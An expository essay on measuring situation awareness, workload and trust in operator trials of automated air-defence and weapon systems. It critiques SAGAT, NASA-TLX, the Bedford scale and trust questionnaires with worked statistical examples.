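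Much less is known about reliability, meaning whether a measure gives consistent results. One review found evidence on SAGAT's reliability in only two of five studies, all of it positive but of low quality. Another cites a study of nursing students in which Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.373 to 0.723. Alpha runs from about 0 to 1 and rises when people who do well on one question also do well on the others. Researchers usually look for at least 0.70. A low alpha is easier to excuse in SAGAT than in a personality test, since an operator who knows a track's altitude may not know where its label came from. Even so, a score built from loosely related answers will be inconsistent from one freeze to the next. Moens and colleagues found no reliability evidence for SART or SPAM.

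Self-ratings do worse on validity. A few studies found moderate correlations between SART and the probe methods, but most found no significant correlation. SART scores rise with scores on NASA-TLX, the standard workload questionnaire, and people's ratings of their own awareness rise with their confidence. Success also inflates the ratings, which makes them especially poor evidence about whether awareness predicts performance. A high rating may accompany good performance only because the operator already knows she did well.

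Endsley is also the main source of evidence against two complaints about SAGAT, that freezes disturb operators and that it tests memory. Her two 1995 studies found support for neither, and her later meta-analysis, which supplied the comparison of intrusion in SPAM and SAGAT, reached the same conclusions. This evidence addresses whether freezes affect performance better than whether they change awareness itself, and Moens and colleagues want more research on the second question.

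### Two readings of the same papers

To find out whether awareness predicts performance, researchers give operators a SAGAT test, measure something like the accuracy of their decisions, and correlate the two sets of scores. The correlation, written r, measures how closely the scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when they fit a rising straight line exactly, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Studies often calculate several correlations, for instance between each of three levels of awareness and each of two measures of performance.

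Endsley gave each paper a single score. A paper got one point if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time. It got half a point if its best result was marginal, with a probability between 5% and 10%, and zero otherwise. To estimate the average strength of the link, she averaged only the significant and marginal correlations. She excluded the rest on the grounds that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures", so some pairs of scores would not be expected to correlate.

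Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that this procedure largely guarantees its result. They took 38 of the 46 papers that Endsley had used for prediction and collected every correlation reported with a numerical value, 241 in all. Only 117 would have passed a significance filter. The mean of all 241 was 0.29, after adjusting for the fact that many came from the same papers. They calculate that the filtered mean of 0.46 overstates this by 56%, and estimate that about 92% of the correlations lie below 0.46.

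The first problem is the rule that one success is enough. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, the median in these papers. A single test will then come out significant only 41% of the time and will miss the other 59%. The median paper reported three correlations for each awareness measure. If the three tests are independent, the chance that all of them miss is

0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59 ≈ 0.21

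so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.79, or nearly 80%. The study would earn its full point four times out of five, although any one of its tests would fail more often than not. The same calculation works for other numbers of tests, and for a world in which awareness and performance have no connection:

| Correlations tested in one study | Chance of at least one success if the true correlation is 0.29 | Chance if the true correlation is zero |
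|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 5% |
| 3 | 79% | 14% |
| 5 | 93% | 23% |
| 10 | over 99% | 40% |

The tests in a real study are not fully independent, because they use the same people, so the true chances are somewhat lower than those in the table. Endsley found that awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies that measured it objectively, but four independent tests per study would produce about 88% even if the true correlation were only 0.29.

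The second problem is that averaging only the correlations that pass a significance threshold can overstate the true correlation. In a study with 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant by Endsley's standard, and about 0.27 to be marginal. If a researcher discards every correlation below 0.27 and averages the rest, the average cannot be less than 0.27, even if the true correlation is 0.1.

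Bakdash and colleagues suspect similar problems elsewhere in Endsley's meta-analysis. In scoring sensitivity, she also gave credit for at least one significant result, and in concluding that SAGAT doesn't intrude, she treated a non-significant effect as no effect. They did not recalculate either result, so there is no corrected figure to replace the 94%, but it deserves caution even though it is high.

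They also list weaknesses in their own figure of 0.29. They did not search the literature systematically, because they aimed to compare two ways of treating the same papers. Ten of the papers counted repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One had ten participants but reported its correlation as though it had 54. They also found 139 "ghost results" in 14 papers, which are associations that the researchers had plainly tested but then omitted or dismissed as non-significant without giving a number. If those correlations were mostly small, as seems likely, 0.29 is still too high.

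The meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021), *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, used a systematic search and covers 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, with ten different measures of awareness. The overall mean was 0.26, and none of the ten measures did much better than a medium-sized correlation, which by convention is about 0.3. The plausible range for an individual correlation ran from −0.15 to 0.60. For a trial team, that range may matter more than the mean, because in a new trial with a new task, awareness might predict performance well, hardly at all, or even slightly in the wrong direction.

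### Endsley's reply

Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) briefly answer the Army group in *Human factors and ergonomics*, their response to Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma, two critics of the whole discipline who had cited the group's work. They object that the Army group ignored how different aspects of awareness logically connect to different aspects of performance, then repeat the 89% and 0.46 figures.

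The objection has some force, because averaging results from relevant and irrelevant pairings of awareness and performance measures will understate how much awareness helps with the tasks that depend on it. In the air-defence trial, knowing how old an identification is should help an operator decide whether to fire on that track, but it shouldn't help her pass a message to the neighbouring unit faster.

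But Endsley picked out the sensible pairings by seeing which ones came out significant, not by logic, and the reply doesn't address this. In a fair test, researchers would state beforehand which queries should predict which outcomes, then report all of those correlations, including the failures. Such a test might well give a figure above 0.26, but until someone runs one on a large scale, 0.46 is not a good estimate of the result.

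A more recent meta-analysis, independent of this dispute, tends to support the same conclusion. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (*Ergonomics*, 2026) combines 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and finds awareness "moderately positively associated" with task performance. Only some of its 265 effect sizes concern performance, because the analysis also covers seven factors that may influence awareness. "Moderately" is imprecise, but it fits a correlation around 0.3 better than one close to 0.5.

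Researchers also disagree, to a lesser extent, about which probe method predicts performance better. Endsley found SAGAT and SPAM equally predictive, with filtered averages of 0.46 and 0.41, but Moens and colleagues, summarising her work, describe SAGAT as more predictive. The Army group found that filtering had inflated SPAM's average less than SAGAT's, so there is little reason to prefer SAGAT for its predictive power, and its sensitivity is a better reason.

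### What a correlation of 0.26 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that is associated with variation in the other. At a correlation of 0.26, differences in awareness scores account for about 7% of the differences in performance. The other 93% is associated with other factors, including skill, luck, scenario difficulty and errors in measuring awareness and performance. At a correlation of 0.46, awareness scores would account for 21%.

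If awareness and performance scores both follow a bell curve and the correlation between them (r) is 0.26, the operator with the higher awareness score in a pair will also be the better performer about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With r at 0.46, the figure would be about 65%, so anyone using awareness scores to choose the better of two gunners would still be wrong about 35% of the time.

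A weak correlation between awareness and performance scores doesn't prove that awareness itself matters little, because unreliable measures lower correlations. If half the variation in a set of SAGAT scores and a fifth of the variation in the performance scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.41 would appear as 0.26. There is too little evidence on reliability to say whether this has happened. Even if it has, a trial team still has only the noisy scores to work with.

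An ordinary correlation can also miss a curved relationship. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) reports such a relationship between the accuracy of a team's awareness and its performance. If, for example, awareness greatly affects performance up to some level but has very little effect beyond it, a trial whose crews are all above that level will find almost no correlation, even though a crew that fell below it could perform much worse. Trials of trained crews in a well-rehearsed scenario could easily miss the relationship this way.

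How well situation-awareness scores predict performance also depends on the task. Studies in sport found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because speed and strength matter so much there. In a weapon trial, very good software could also make the correlation low, because performance would no longer depend much on the operator. A low correlation may therefore mean that the measure is bad, or that it is a good measure of awareness the operator does not need as long as the software is right.

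### Is situation awareness a circular idea?

Some critics think the concept of situation awareness explains nothing, however well the scores predict performance. Suppose a crew fires on a friendly jet and investigators conclude that it had lost situation awareness. The reasoning is circular if their only evidence for the loss is the error it is supposed to explain.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made this criticism in 2004, calling situation awareness a "folk model", a common-sense label that people mistake for a scientific explanation. In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), Dekker objects that accident investigators use the label too readily. He notes that 85% of the reports Australia's transport safety bureau produced in 1996 referred to a "loss of situation awareness". A phrase that fits so many accidents doesn't distinguish one from another, and it tends to lead investigators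 to blame the person instead of examining the system.

Endsley and Sasangohar regard the 2004 critique as thoroughly debunked. That is too strong for accident reports, which often infer poor awareness from an accident and then use it to explain the accident. Probes can avoid this circularity because testers can score the answers without knowing whether the operator went on to fire. An operator may answer every probe correctly and still hit an airliner, or answer every probe wrongly and avoid hitting it only because it changes course. A trial could therefore show that awareness doesn't predict outcomes.

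If situation-awareness scores were only another name for success, as the charge of circularity implies, they would correlate almost perfectly with performance. The mean correlation is 0.26, and some correlations are near or below zero, so the two are different things. The low mean also shows that situation awareness is a weaker predictor of performance than its supporters had claimed.

Careless researchers can make the reasoning circular again. Bakdash and colleagues argue that Endsley's filter does this, because a researcher who counts only significant results as relevant cannot discover that awareness fails to predict performance. The reasoning also becomes circular when testers use performance as a proxy for awareness, which Moens and colleagues call erroneous. An observer who rates a crew's awareness after watching it shoot down the right aircraft risks the same mistake.

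*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* proposes treating awareness and workload mainly as products of the way researchers measure them, rather than as things that exist in the operator's head independently of measurement. On this view, "situation awareness" in a trial report means roughly "what the SAGAT questions measured", and the score is justified if it is useful. A trial team can accept that, but the score's usefulness depends heavily on how well it predicts performance, and the evidence that it does so is modest.

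*Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to Dekker, argues that systems lose awareness, not people. In the case of track 12, the other unit knew that its report was four minutes old and the software stored the time, but the operator never saw it. Nobody's mind failed in any obvious way. Explaining such a failure at the level of the system is often better, and more useful to the engineers. However, Moens and colleagues found few tools for measuring a system's awareness, so a team that accepts the argument will mostly have to keep questioning individuals.

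### From a score to a conclusion

A probe score is safest to use as evidence of whether operators know the specific fact being tested. If operators give the correct age of an identification about twice as often with a new display as with the old one, the team has good reason to think that the new display conveys that age better. To claim that crews with the new display will also fire on fewer friendly aircraft, the team has to count wrongful engagements, which it can do in a simulator.

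Counting errors sometimes doesn't help because the worst errors are rare. If ten crews work through a scenario and none fires on an airliner with either of two displays, the performance data can't show which display is better, but the awareness data still might. This is probably the best argument for measuring awareness in a weapon trial. A crew that repeatedly fails to notice an airliner behind its target has had a near miss, and the trial team can see that the display needs work without a correlation between awareness and performance.

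Conclusions about individuals are much riskier. An awareness score that is right 58% of the time, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, is no basis for certifying one operator and rejecting another. A team that wants to connect awareness with performance should specify before the trial which queries it will compare with which outcomes, and publish all the results so that nobody can select the favourable ones afterwards.

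A wrong answer is usually more informative about a particular decision than a right one. If an operator believed that a four-minute-old identification was less than a minute old, and didn't check it between the freeze and the shot, they cannot have taken its real age into account. A right answer doesn't show whether the operator weighed the age carefully or fired without considering it.

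## What do workload ratings tell a trial team?

An operator with thirty tracks on her screen may not have enough time or attention to weigh evidence. Testers usually try to find out whether she does by asking her to rate her workload. The Pentagon's 2019 memorandum requires testers to measure workload, so American operational tests should routinely produce such ratings. Testers commonly use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) form.

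### NASA-TLX, from form to score

Sandra Hart of NASA and Lowell Staveland of San Jose State University developed NASA-TLX in the 1980s, drawing on 16 experiments that ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. They had noticed that people mean different things by workload. Some rate the difficulty of the task and others rate their own effort, so answers to a single question about overall workload vary widely. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes how they tried to reduce this variation by splitting the question into six dimensions and letting each person indicate which ones mattered.

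After a run, the operator marks a point on a line for each dimension. Five of the lines run from "low" to "high", but the performance line runs from "good" to "poor" because good performance usually goes with lower workload. The testers then convert each mark into a number up to 100.

The weights come from comparing the dimensions two at a time. Six dimensions make 15 pairs, and for each pair the operator picks the one that contributed more to the workload of this particular task. The number of times she picks a dimension, from 0 to 5, is its weight. An air-defence operator might give these invented answers:

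| Dimension | What she rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | How well she met the goals (high means poorly) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work | 65 | 3 | 195 |
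| Frustration | Feeling stressed or irritated, as against relaxed | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | | 300 | 15 | 990 |

Her weighted score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. Some teams skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives 300 ÷ 6 = 50. The same ratings therefore produce scores 16 points apart. Half of that gap comes from the physical rating of 10, which has a weight of one sixth in the unweighted score and zero in the weighted one.

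Hart and Staveland tested the weighting on six men who performed 13 different tasks. The weighted scores varied less from person to person than a single overall rating did, and changed more when a task became harder. In a separate study, people rated the same tasks twice, four weeks apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83. The group of six was small, but the form takes under a minute to fill in, plus two minutes to compare the pairs, and its use spread quickly.

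The NASA-TLX's popularity is weak evidence of its quality. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* attributes its dominance to a snowball effect, in which well-known scales attract more users because they are well known, and found no sign that researchers had steadily improved its validity. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, gives the scale 38% on a checklist of good practice in scale development in its entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025). That score reflects how Hart and Staveland built the scale, which can still be useful despite the low mark.

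### The Bedford scale and spare capacity

Test pilots often use a simpler scale, which researchers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Bedford, England, developed with them by trial and error. The pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions to reach a single rating from 1 to 10. Roscoe sets out the decision tree in *Inflight Assessment of Workload Using Pilot Ratings and Heart Rate*.

The pilot first asks whether it was possible to complete the task. If it wasn't, the rating is 10. If it was, he asks whether the workload was tolerable. If it wasn't, he chooses between 7 (very little spare capacity, but no doubt about keeping up the effort), 8 (almost none, and difficulty keeping it up) and 9 (none, and serious doubts about keeping it up). If the workload was tolerable, he asks whether it was satisfactory without reduction. He chooses a rating from 1 to 3 if it was, meaning he had enough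 capacity for everything else he would want to do, and from 4 to 6 if he had to give other tasks less attention than he would like.

Spare capacity is useful for studying judgment because checking the software's recommendation is often an extra task that people drop when they are busy. An operator who rates an engagement at 5 may be reporting that she couldn't check as carefully as she wanted. But this depends on what the team asked her to rate. If the task was to process the software's proposals, checking them uses her spare capacity. If the task was to decide whether each track was a valid target, checking is part of the task, and a rating of 2 could mean either that checking was easy or that she didn't do it. Roscoe considers it almost essential to specify the task precisely.

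He also warns that the steps on the scale are not equal and that one pilot's ratings can't be compared with another's, since they depend on personal experience. Finally, he warns that the method works best when a pilot is flying a demanding task by hand and is less valuable when the pilot is only monitoring. This is the most awkward limitation for autonomous weapons, because an operator who supervises one spends most of her time monitoring. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), nobody has yet developed a pilot rating scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI systems.

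### Can six ratings become one number?

The arithmetic in the worked example assumes that the ratings form an interval scale, which has equal steps, like degrees Celsius. Ordinal numbers only put things in order, like finishing places in a race. Hart and Staveland conceded at the outset that their ratings might not reach the interval level.

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, found that analysts can mostly treat each dimension of the index as an interval scale when they study groups, but only as an ordinal scale when they study one person. Their results also suggest that combining the dimensions, with or without weights, is mathematically meaningless.

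An example with two of the dimensions shows the technical sense of "meaningless" here. Suppose an operator rates the old display 90 for mental demand and 20 for frustration, and the new one 60 and 40. The averages are 55 and 50, so the new display looks easier. But if her frustration ratings show only order, a tester could replace the 40 with a 60 without losing information, because 60 is still more than 20. The new display would then average 60 and look harder, although nothing about the operator has changed.

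The problem is milder for groups. Even if ten points on the frustration scale always mean the same amount of frustration, they need not equal ten points on the time pressure scale, because the two scales measure different things.

Bolton and colleagues recommend analysing the six dimensions separately. This is good advice for a trial team anyway, because a time pressure score of 70 helps them see what to fix more than an overall workload score of 66 does. However, as with awareness scores, making more comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. Operational testers commonly accept a 20% risk of a false alarm on each comparison, according to *A Multi-Method Approach to Evaluating Human-System Interactions during Operational Testing* (Thomas, Wojton and colleagues, 2017). If the six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. The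 ratings are correlated, so the real figure is somewhat lower.

The design of the form also affects the ratings. *Design Matters* (2025) reports that studies follow no standard for the look of the scale or for rounding the marks, and that both affect the results. Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, found that the response format and the rounding significantly changed the distribution of ratings, and that the reversed performance scale confuses people and leads them to give wrong answers. Hart and Staveland found that ratings on a computer averaged 7 points higher than ratings on paper, but the pattern across tasks was nearly identical. A team that uses one format throughout can therefore still compare its own conditions, but comparing this year's tablet scores with last year's paper scores is much riskier.

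Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) looked for a shorter form in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, using ratings from 716 simulator missions by 20 combat-ready F/A-18 pilots. Physical demand mattered least, as expected in a simulator that doesn't move. An average of the other five dimensions ranked the missions almost exactly as the full unweighted score did, with a correlation of 0.98. An average of only mental demand, time pressure and frustration had a correlation of 0.83 with the full score, and the researchers recommend it when time is short.

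These correlations are inflated because the short score is part of the full score, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. Mansikka and Virtanen did not check the short version against an independent measure of workload, and leave this to future research. Their analysis also gives some support to Bolton and colleagues, because mental demand, time pressure and frustration tended to rise and fall together, while effort and performance formed a separate group. The overall score therefore averages two things that were only loosely related. The three-dimension version drops effort and performance. A team interested in whether operators were checking would probably miss the effort rating most.

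### Does the score predict anything?

One reply to these objections is operationalism, the view that workload, like situation awareness, is whatever the researchers' form measures, and that the score only has to predict something useful. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, compare a workload scale used this way to a quality-of-life questionnaire that mixes health, social support and satisfaction at work. The questionnaire may not measure any single thing, but it could still predict who is at risk of suicide.

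This defence is reasonable, and it greatly weakens the charge that the score is "meaningless". But the score's value then depends on whether it predicts performance, and the evidence for that is mixed. Matthews and colleagues compiled ten measures of performance from groups of 101 to 342 people doing demanding tasks, such as long vigils and simulated surveillance with a ground robot. Higher overall workload ratings went with significantly worse performance on only four of the ten, and the strongest correlation was −0.35. The most predictive part of NASA-TLX was people's rating of their own performance, which isn't workload in any ordinary sense. It correlated significantly with seven of the ten measures, and the strongest correlation was −0.50.

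Results from ordinary computer tasks are no more encouraging. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) compared NASA-TLX with a newer workload questionnaire in a controlled experiment and found little evidence that the two agreed or that either detected the differences that matter to interface designers. An earlier review they cite counted 68 definitions of mental workload.

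Matthews and colleagues are more positive about how workload measurement has worked in practice. They cite cases in which it helped engineers improve aircraft, and they think comparing the same person across conditions may work better than comparing different people. Trials usually compare the same crews across conditions, which is one reason to keep using the ratings.

### When ratings and performance part company

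Workload ratings and performance can move in different directions, which researchers call dissociation. For example, people may do better with one design but find it harder. Wickens and Yeh (1988), in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, offer a theory of why this happens. In their theory, performance depends on how much mental effort people put in, how efficiently they use it, and how far their tasks compete for the same resources, such as vision. People feel more workload as they put in more effort and as demands on their working memory increase. An operator who tries harder may therefore perform better and report more workload.

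In an earlier report for NASA, the same two researchers found that ratings were less sensitive than performance to competition between tasks. Ratings and performance diverged when the researchers raised demand by adding simultaneous tasks or display elements.

Workload ratings could mislead an air-defence trial in two ways. Suppose engineers add a panel that shows the source and age of every identification. Crews may catch more stale labels yet rate their workload higher, because there is more to look at. A team that went by the ratings alone would reject the better display. Now suppose the engineers replace spoken radio messages with text. Crews could miss more, because reading competes with watching the tracks in a way that listening doesn't, yet their ratings might hardly change.

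Another weakness of workload ratings is that operators give them after the work is done. Hart and Staveland explain that people remember only the most recent part of an experience directly and have to reconstruct the rest. Matthews and colleagues add that peaks in workload can disproportionately influence this reconstruction. After a half-hour scenario with twenty-nine quiet minutes and one very demanding one, an operator might rate the workload high or low, depending on what they remember and when the demanding minute came.

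The outcome can also affect the score, partly by design. If the operator in the worked example learns before filling in the form that she fired on a friendly jet, she may change her performance rating from 40 to 90. That would raise her weighted score from 66 to about 73 and her unweighted score from 50 to about 58, although she worked no harder. Her frustration rating would probably rise too. Testers can avoid some of this by collecting the ratings before anyone discusses the results. They can also ask for ratings during the run, as Roscoe prefers, but this interrupts the work they want to measure.

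### Secondary tasks and signals from the body

A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity without relying on the operator's opinion. In a driving simulator, a researcher might play a beep every few seconds and have the driver press a button as fast as possible. If the driver reacts more slowly on bends, the driver presumably has less attention left over there.

Timing how quickly an operator presses a button after a beep has several weaknesses in a weapon trial. She may decide how much attention the beeps deserve. Her response times may not show that her eyes are overloaded, since hearing and vision draw on partly separate resources, and a slow press may only mean that her hand was busy. The beeps also add to her workload. A team can make the measure less artificial by timing a job she has to do anyway, such as answering routine radio calls.

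Heart rate is easy to record, even in flight. Roscoe's team attached two electrodes to the pilot's chest, working on the theory that the body's arousal rises to meet the demands of a task. Continuous recording lets testers see exactly when heart rate changed, and Roscoe notes that showing pilots their own traces often helped them remember. But physical effort and hard manoeuvres also raise heart rate, and responses vary so much between people that each pilot's readings can only be compared with his own. In about one pilot in five, heart rate and workload ratings agreed poorly, and Roscoe did not know for certain why.

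Adding more sensors hasn't solved the problem. Matthews and colleagues describe a study in which ratings and the signals from five kinds of sensor were largely independent of one another. They also cite four simulation studies, in settings including nuclear plant control and unmanned vehicles. In all four, harder conditions raised the ratings and changed at least one bodily signal, but the pattern of signals differed between settings. Researchers usually take less variation in the time between heartbeats as a sign of high workload, yet in some studies the variation increased when the task got harder. Pupil size responds to room lighting as well as mental effort, and movement disturbs recordings of brain activity.

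A trial team can't use a heart monitor or an EEG cap to check whether workload ratings are "true". But if the recordings change suddenly twenty seconds before an engagement, the team knows to ask the operator about those twenty seconds.

### Ratings and reaction times in an attack helicopter

Thomas and colleagues describe an operational test in which testers paired NASA-TLX with a behavioural measure. Ten attack-helicopter pilots flew 22 realistic missions to find and destroy threats, in teams of two helicopters with two pilots each. On some missions they had a new threat-detection technology that put an icon on the screen for each possible threat. The testers also varied the number of threats. After each mission the pilots filled in NASA-TLX, and the targeting software recorded how long the team took to lock on to its first threat.

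The researchers published the detection times only as standard deviations from the overall average, to protect sensitive information. Positive values are slower than average.

| Condition | Missions | Mean NASA-TLX | Time to first threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few threats, no technology | 4 | 24.9 | 1.51 |
| Few threats, with technology | 8 | 23.3 | −0.35 |
| Many threats, no technology | 4 | 17.7 | −0.64 |
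| Many threats, with technology | 6 | 22.4 | −0.11 |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the technology helped when there were few threats and got in the way when there were many. The pilots' comments suggested that this was because they had to move the cursor over each icon and select it to learn more, and with many threats the icons cluttered the screen, so it was easier to look out of the window. But the testers hadn't collected comments systematically, so this explanation remains a guess.

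With many threats, pilots who had the technology were slower and reported more work, so detection times and workload ratings agreed. With few threats, the technology greatly cut detection times but lowered the ratings by less than 2 points. The researchers stress that the two measures showed the same pattern and take this as evidence that the effect was real, but they acknowledge in the accompanying slides that NASA-TLX alone would have implied no benefit with few threats. A programme that relied on the questionnaire could have dropped a device that helped pilots find threats much faster when there were few of them.

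Detection time is also a doubtful measure of workload, because a team should find its first threat sooner when there are more threats to find, however hard anyone is working. It may be better to treat detection time as a measure of performance, in which case the test is a small example of dissociation. Four missions per condition are too few to settle this. Pairing the timings with the ratings was still clearly worthwhile, since the targeting software already recorded them and they changed the conclusion.

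### Red lines

Commanders and programme managers would like a red line, a score above which workload is too high. The Bedford scale has one between 6 and 7, where the pilot stops calling the workload tolerable. A rating of 7 or higher is a useful warning from the person doing the job, but it is one pilot's opinion, and another might draw the line elsewhere.

NASA-TLX has no such boundary. Hart and Staveland say that the scale of workload has no clear zero or upper limit, and that absolute judgments and comparisons between different types of task are generally not meaningful. The F/A-18 pilots' unweighted scores averaged 43 and the helicopter pilots' averaged 22, but these scores don't show that fighter missions were twice as hard. The scoring method alone could also change whether an operator counts as overloaded. With a red line at 60, the operator in the worked example is above it if the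 team uses weights but well below it otherwise.

Matthews and colleagues accept that a red line could be valid for a specific kind of task if certain evidence supports it. The questions must suit the task, and people must not distort their answers to make a good impression. The ratings must reflect a single underlying quantity and predict both performance and spare capacity. Using the line must also lead to better decisions. Workload scales have a fairly good record of practical benefits, but there is little evidence on distorted answers or a single underlying quantity. A published cut-off without this support is at best a rule of thumb for the task, form and scoring method used to derive it.

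A team could find its own red line by adding aircraft to a simulated scenario until crews begin to make serious mistakes, then noting their workload ratings. The result would apply to that console and to similar crews. It would show where performance breaks down, but judgment could fail earlier. If the software is usually right, crews could stop checking its proposals long before their results get worse.

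### Too busy to check, or no longer checking

High workload can keep an operator from exercising judgment. Hart and Staveland observe that people who feel overloaded drop tasks, respond quickly or accept a lower standard. Checking a recommendation is an easy task to drop, because the console will usually accept an approval without a check. An operator who reports extreme time pressure during an engagement may have had no real chance to assess the evidence. But she may also have been short of time because she checked everything, so a high rating doesn't show that she failed to exercise judgment.

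Dropping tasks reduces the workload operators experience, so their ratings can hide the fact that they were overloaded. An operator who is overwhelmed at the start of a scenario and copes by approving every proposal may still rate the workload as moderate at the end.

Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a crew's mental demand rating falls from 70 to 25 when it gets new software. The software may show the source and age of each identification beside the track, so the crew can check it at a glance instead of going through three menus. Or the crew may have stopped checking. Either change would satisfy a programme manager who wanted lower workload, though skipping the checks would probably lower the score more.

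Trials that report workload beside trust face the same ambiguity. To resolve it, a team needs to know what the operators did with the time they saved. On displays where operators have to open the identification page, the team can check the console log to see whether they still opened it and how long they spent there before approving. Workload ratings for individual engagements would be more informative than one rating for the whole half hour, because an operator can have an easy session overall but only eight seconds for a critical decision.

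## What do trust questionnaires measure?

A crew that comes to trust its software might stop checking it. Testers usually measure trust by asking operators after a run to rate statements such as "The system is dependable" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The ratings describe the operators' attitude to the software, not what they do with it.

### How researchers build and check a scale

Researchers collect candidate statements, called items, from theory, interviews or older questionnaires. They then ask a large group of people to fill in a draft, and use factor analysis to find groups of items whose ratings correlate. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, pooled answers from six US Army studies in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulation. Ratings of "The system is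 dependable" and "The system is reliable" correlated at 0.90. Ratings of "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system" correlated at only 0.38, after the researchers reversed the scoring of the second item so that a high score meant less wariness.

Factor analysis explains such a pattern by assuming that a few underlying attitudes, the factors, produce all the answers:

answer = loading × factor + remainder

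The loading measures how strongly an answer depends on the factor, and is usually between 0 and 1 for a relevant item. If two answers are related only through the factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. In the Army data, "The system provides security" had a loading of 0.93 and "I can trust the system" had 0.90, so the predicted correlation was about 0.84, and the actual correlation was 0.81. If one factor doesn't reproduce the correlations well, the analyst tries two.

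A scale should also be reliable, meaning consistent, which researchers often check with Cronbach's alpha. But asking nearly the same question twice can easily produce a high alpha. In the Army data, a scale made of only "dependable" and "reliable" would have an alpha of about 0.95, far above the usual standard, even though it would leave out most of what people mean by trust.

The most demanding check is criterion validity, which is whether the score predicts something outside the questionnaire that trust should predict. For example, operators with higher scores should be less inclined to double-check the software. This check matters because people could answer the questionnaire very consistently and still be reporting how much they liked the screen rather than how much they trusted the software.

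### From "sneaky" to twelve statements

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the best-known trust questionnaire in work for the US Air Force. They reported it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), although most researchers cite the journal version from 2000. They wanted to start from how people use the word "trust", rather than from their own theories of it as the writers of earlier questionnaires had done.

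The researchers began by asking seven graduate students of linguistics or English to describe trust and distrust and to sort 138 words by whether they were related to trust. They then added words from the students' descriptions and dropped irrelevant or ambiguous ones, which left 96. Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, some for trust between people, some for trust in automated systems and some for trust in general. The researchers kept 30 of the most strongly related words, and another 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs.

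A cluster analysis then grouped the words that people had judged most alike, and the researchers wrote one statement for each group. Some of the groups for automated systems were:

| Words in the group | Statement |
|---|---|
| Sneaky, steal | The system behaves in an underhanded manner |
| Cruel, harm | The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome |
| Assurance, confidence | I am confident in the system |
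| Honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship, love | The system is reliable |
| Familiarity | I am familiar with the system |

The first five of the twelve statements are about distrust. They describe the system as deceptive, underhanded or likely to cause harm, or the operator as suspicious or wary of it. The other seven are about confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity. To score the form, a tester subtracts each of the first five ratings from 8 and adds the results to the other seven ratings, so totals run from 12 to 84. Suppose an operator rates the distrust statements 2, 1, 3, 4 and 2. These become 6, 7, 5, 4 and 6, which add up to 28. If her other seven ratings add up to 34, her trust score is 62.

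The participants rated words rather than a real system, and the researchers later turned the words into statements. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) gives the scale 46% on its checklist, slightly more than it gives NASA-TLX, and notes that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements before publication. It also finds no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues acknowledged the lack of testing and proposed degrading an automated system to see whether people relied on it less and also rated it lower.

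The order of the items may matter too. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found evidence in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the original form skews towards positive ratings. A plausible reason is that an operator who has just denied that a radar console is "deceptive" and "underhanded" then rates it more generously on "dependable". Her denials also count as trust once the tester reverse-scores them, though they may only mean that she finds the questions odd.

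### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Adding all twelve ratings together makes sense only if distrust is simply low trust. Jian and colleagues concluded that it is because the words' average ratings for trust and for distrust correlated at about −0.95. But this correlation is across words, so it shows that "loyalty" suggests trust about as strongly as it rules out distrust, not that an operator who trusts her software has little distrust of it. She might think it excellent in general and still be wary of what it does with small drones.

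Wright and colleagues, however, analysed answers about actual systems and found that two related factors fitted the data, one for the five distrust items and one for the rest. The factors had a correlation of 0.56. They had set out to replicate an earlier study of 60 students, which had reached the same conclusion. The familiarity item fitted worst, and they suggest rewording it or perhaps dropping it.

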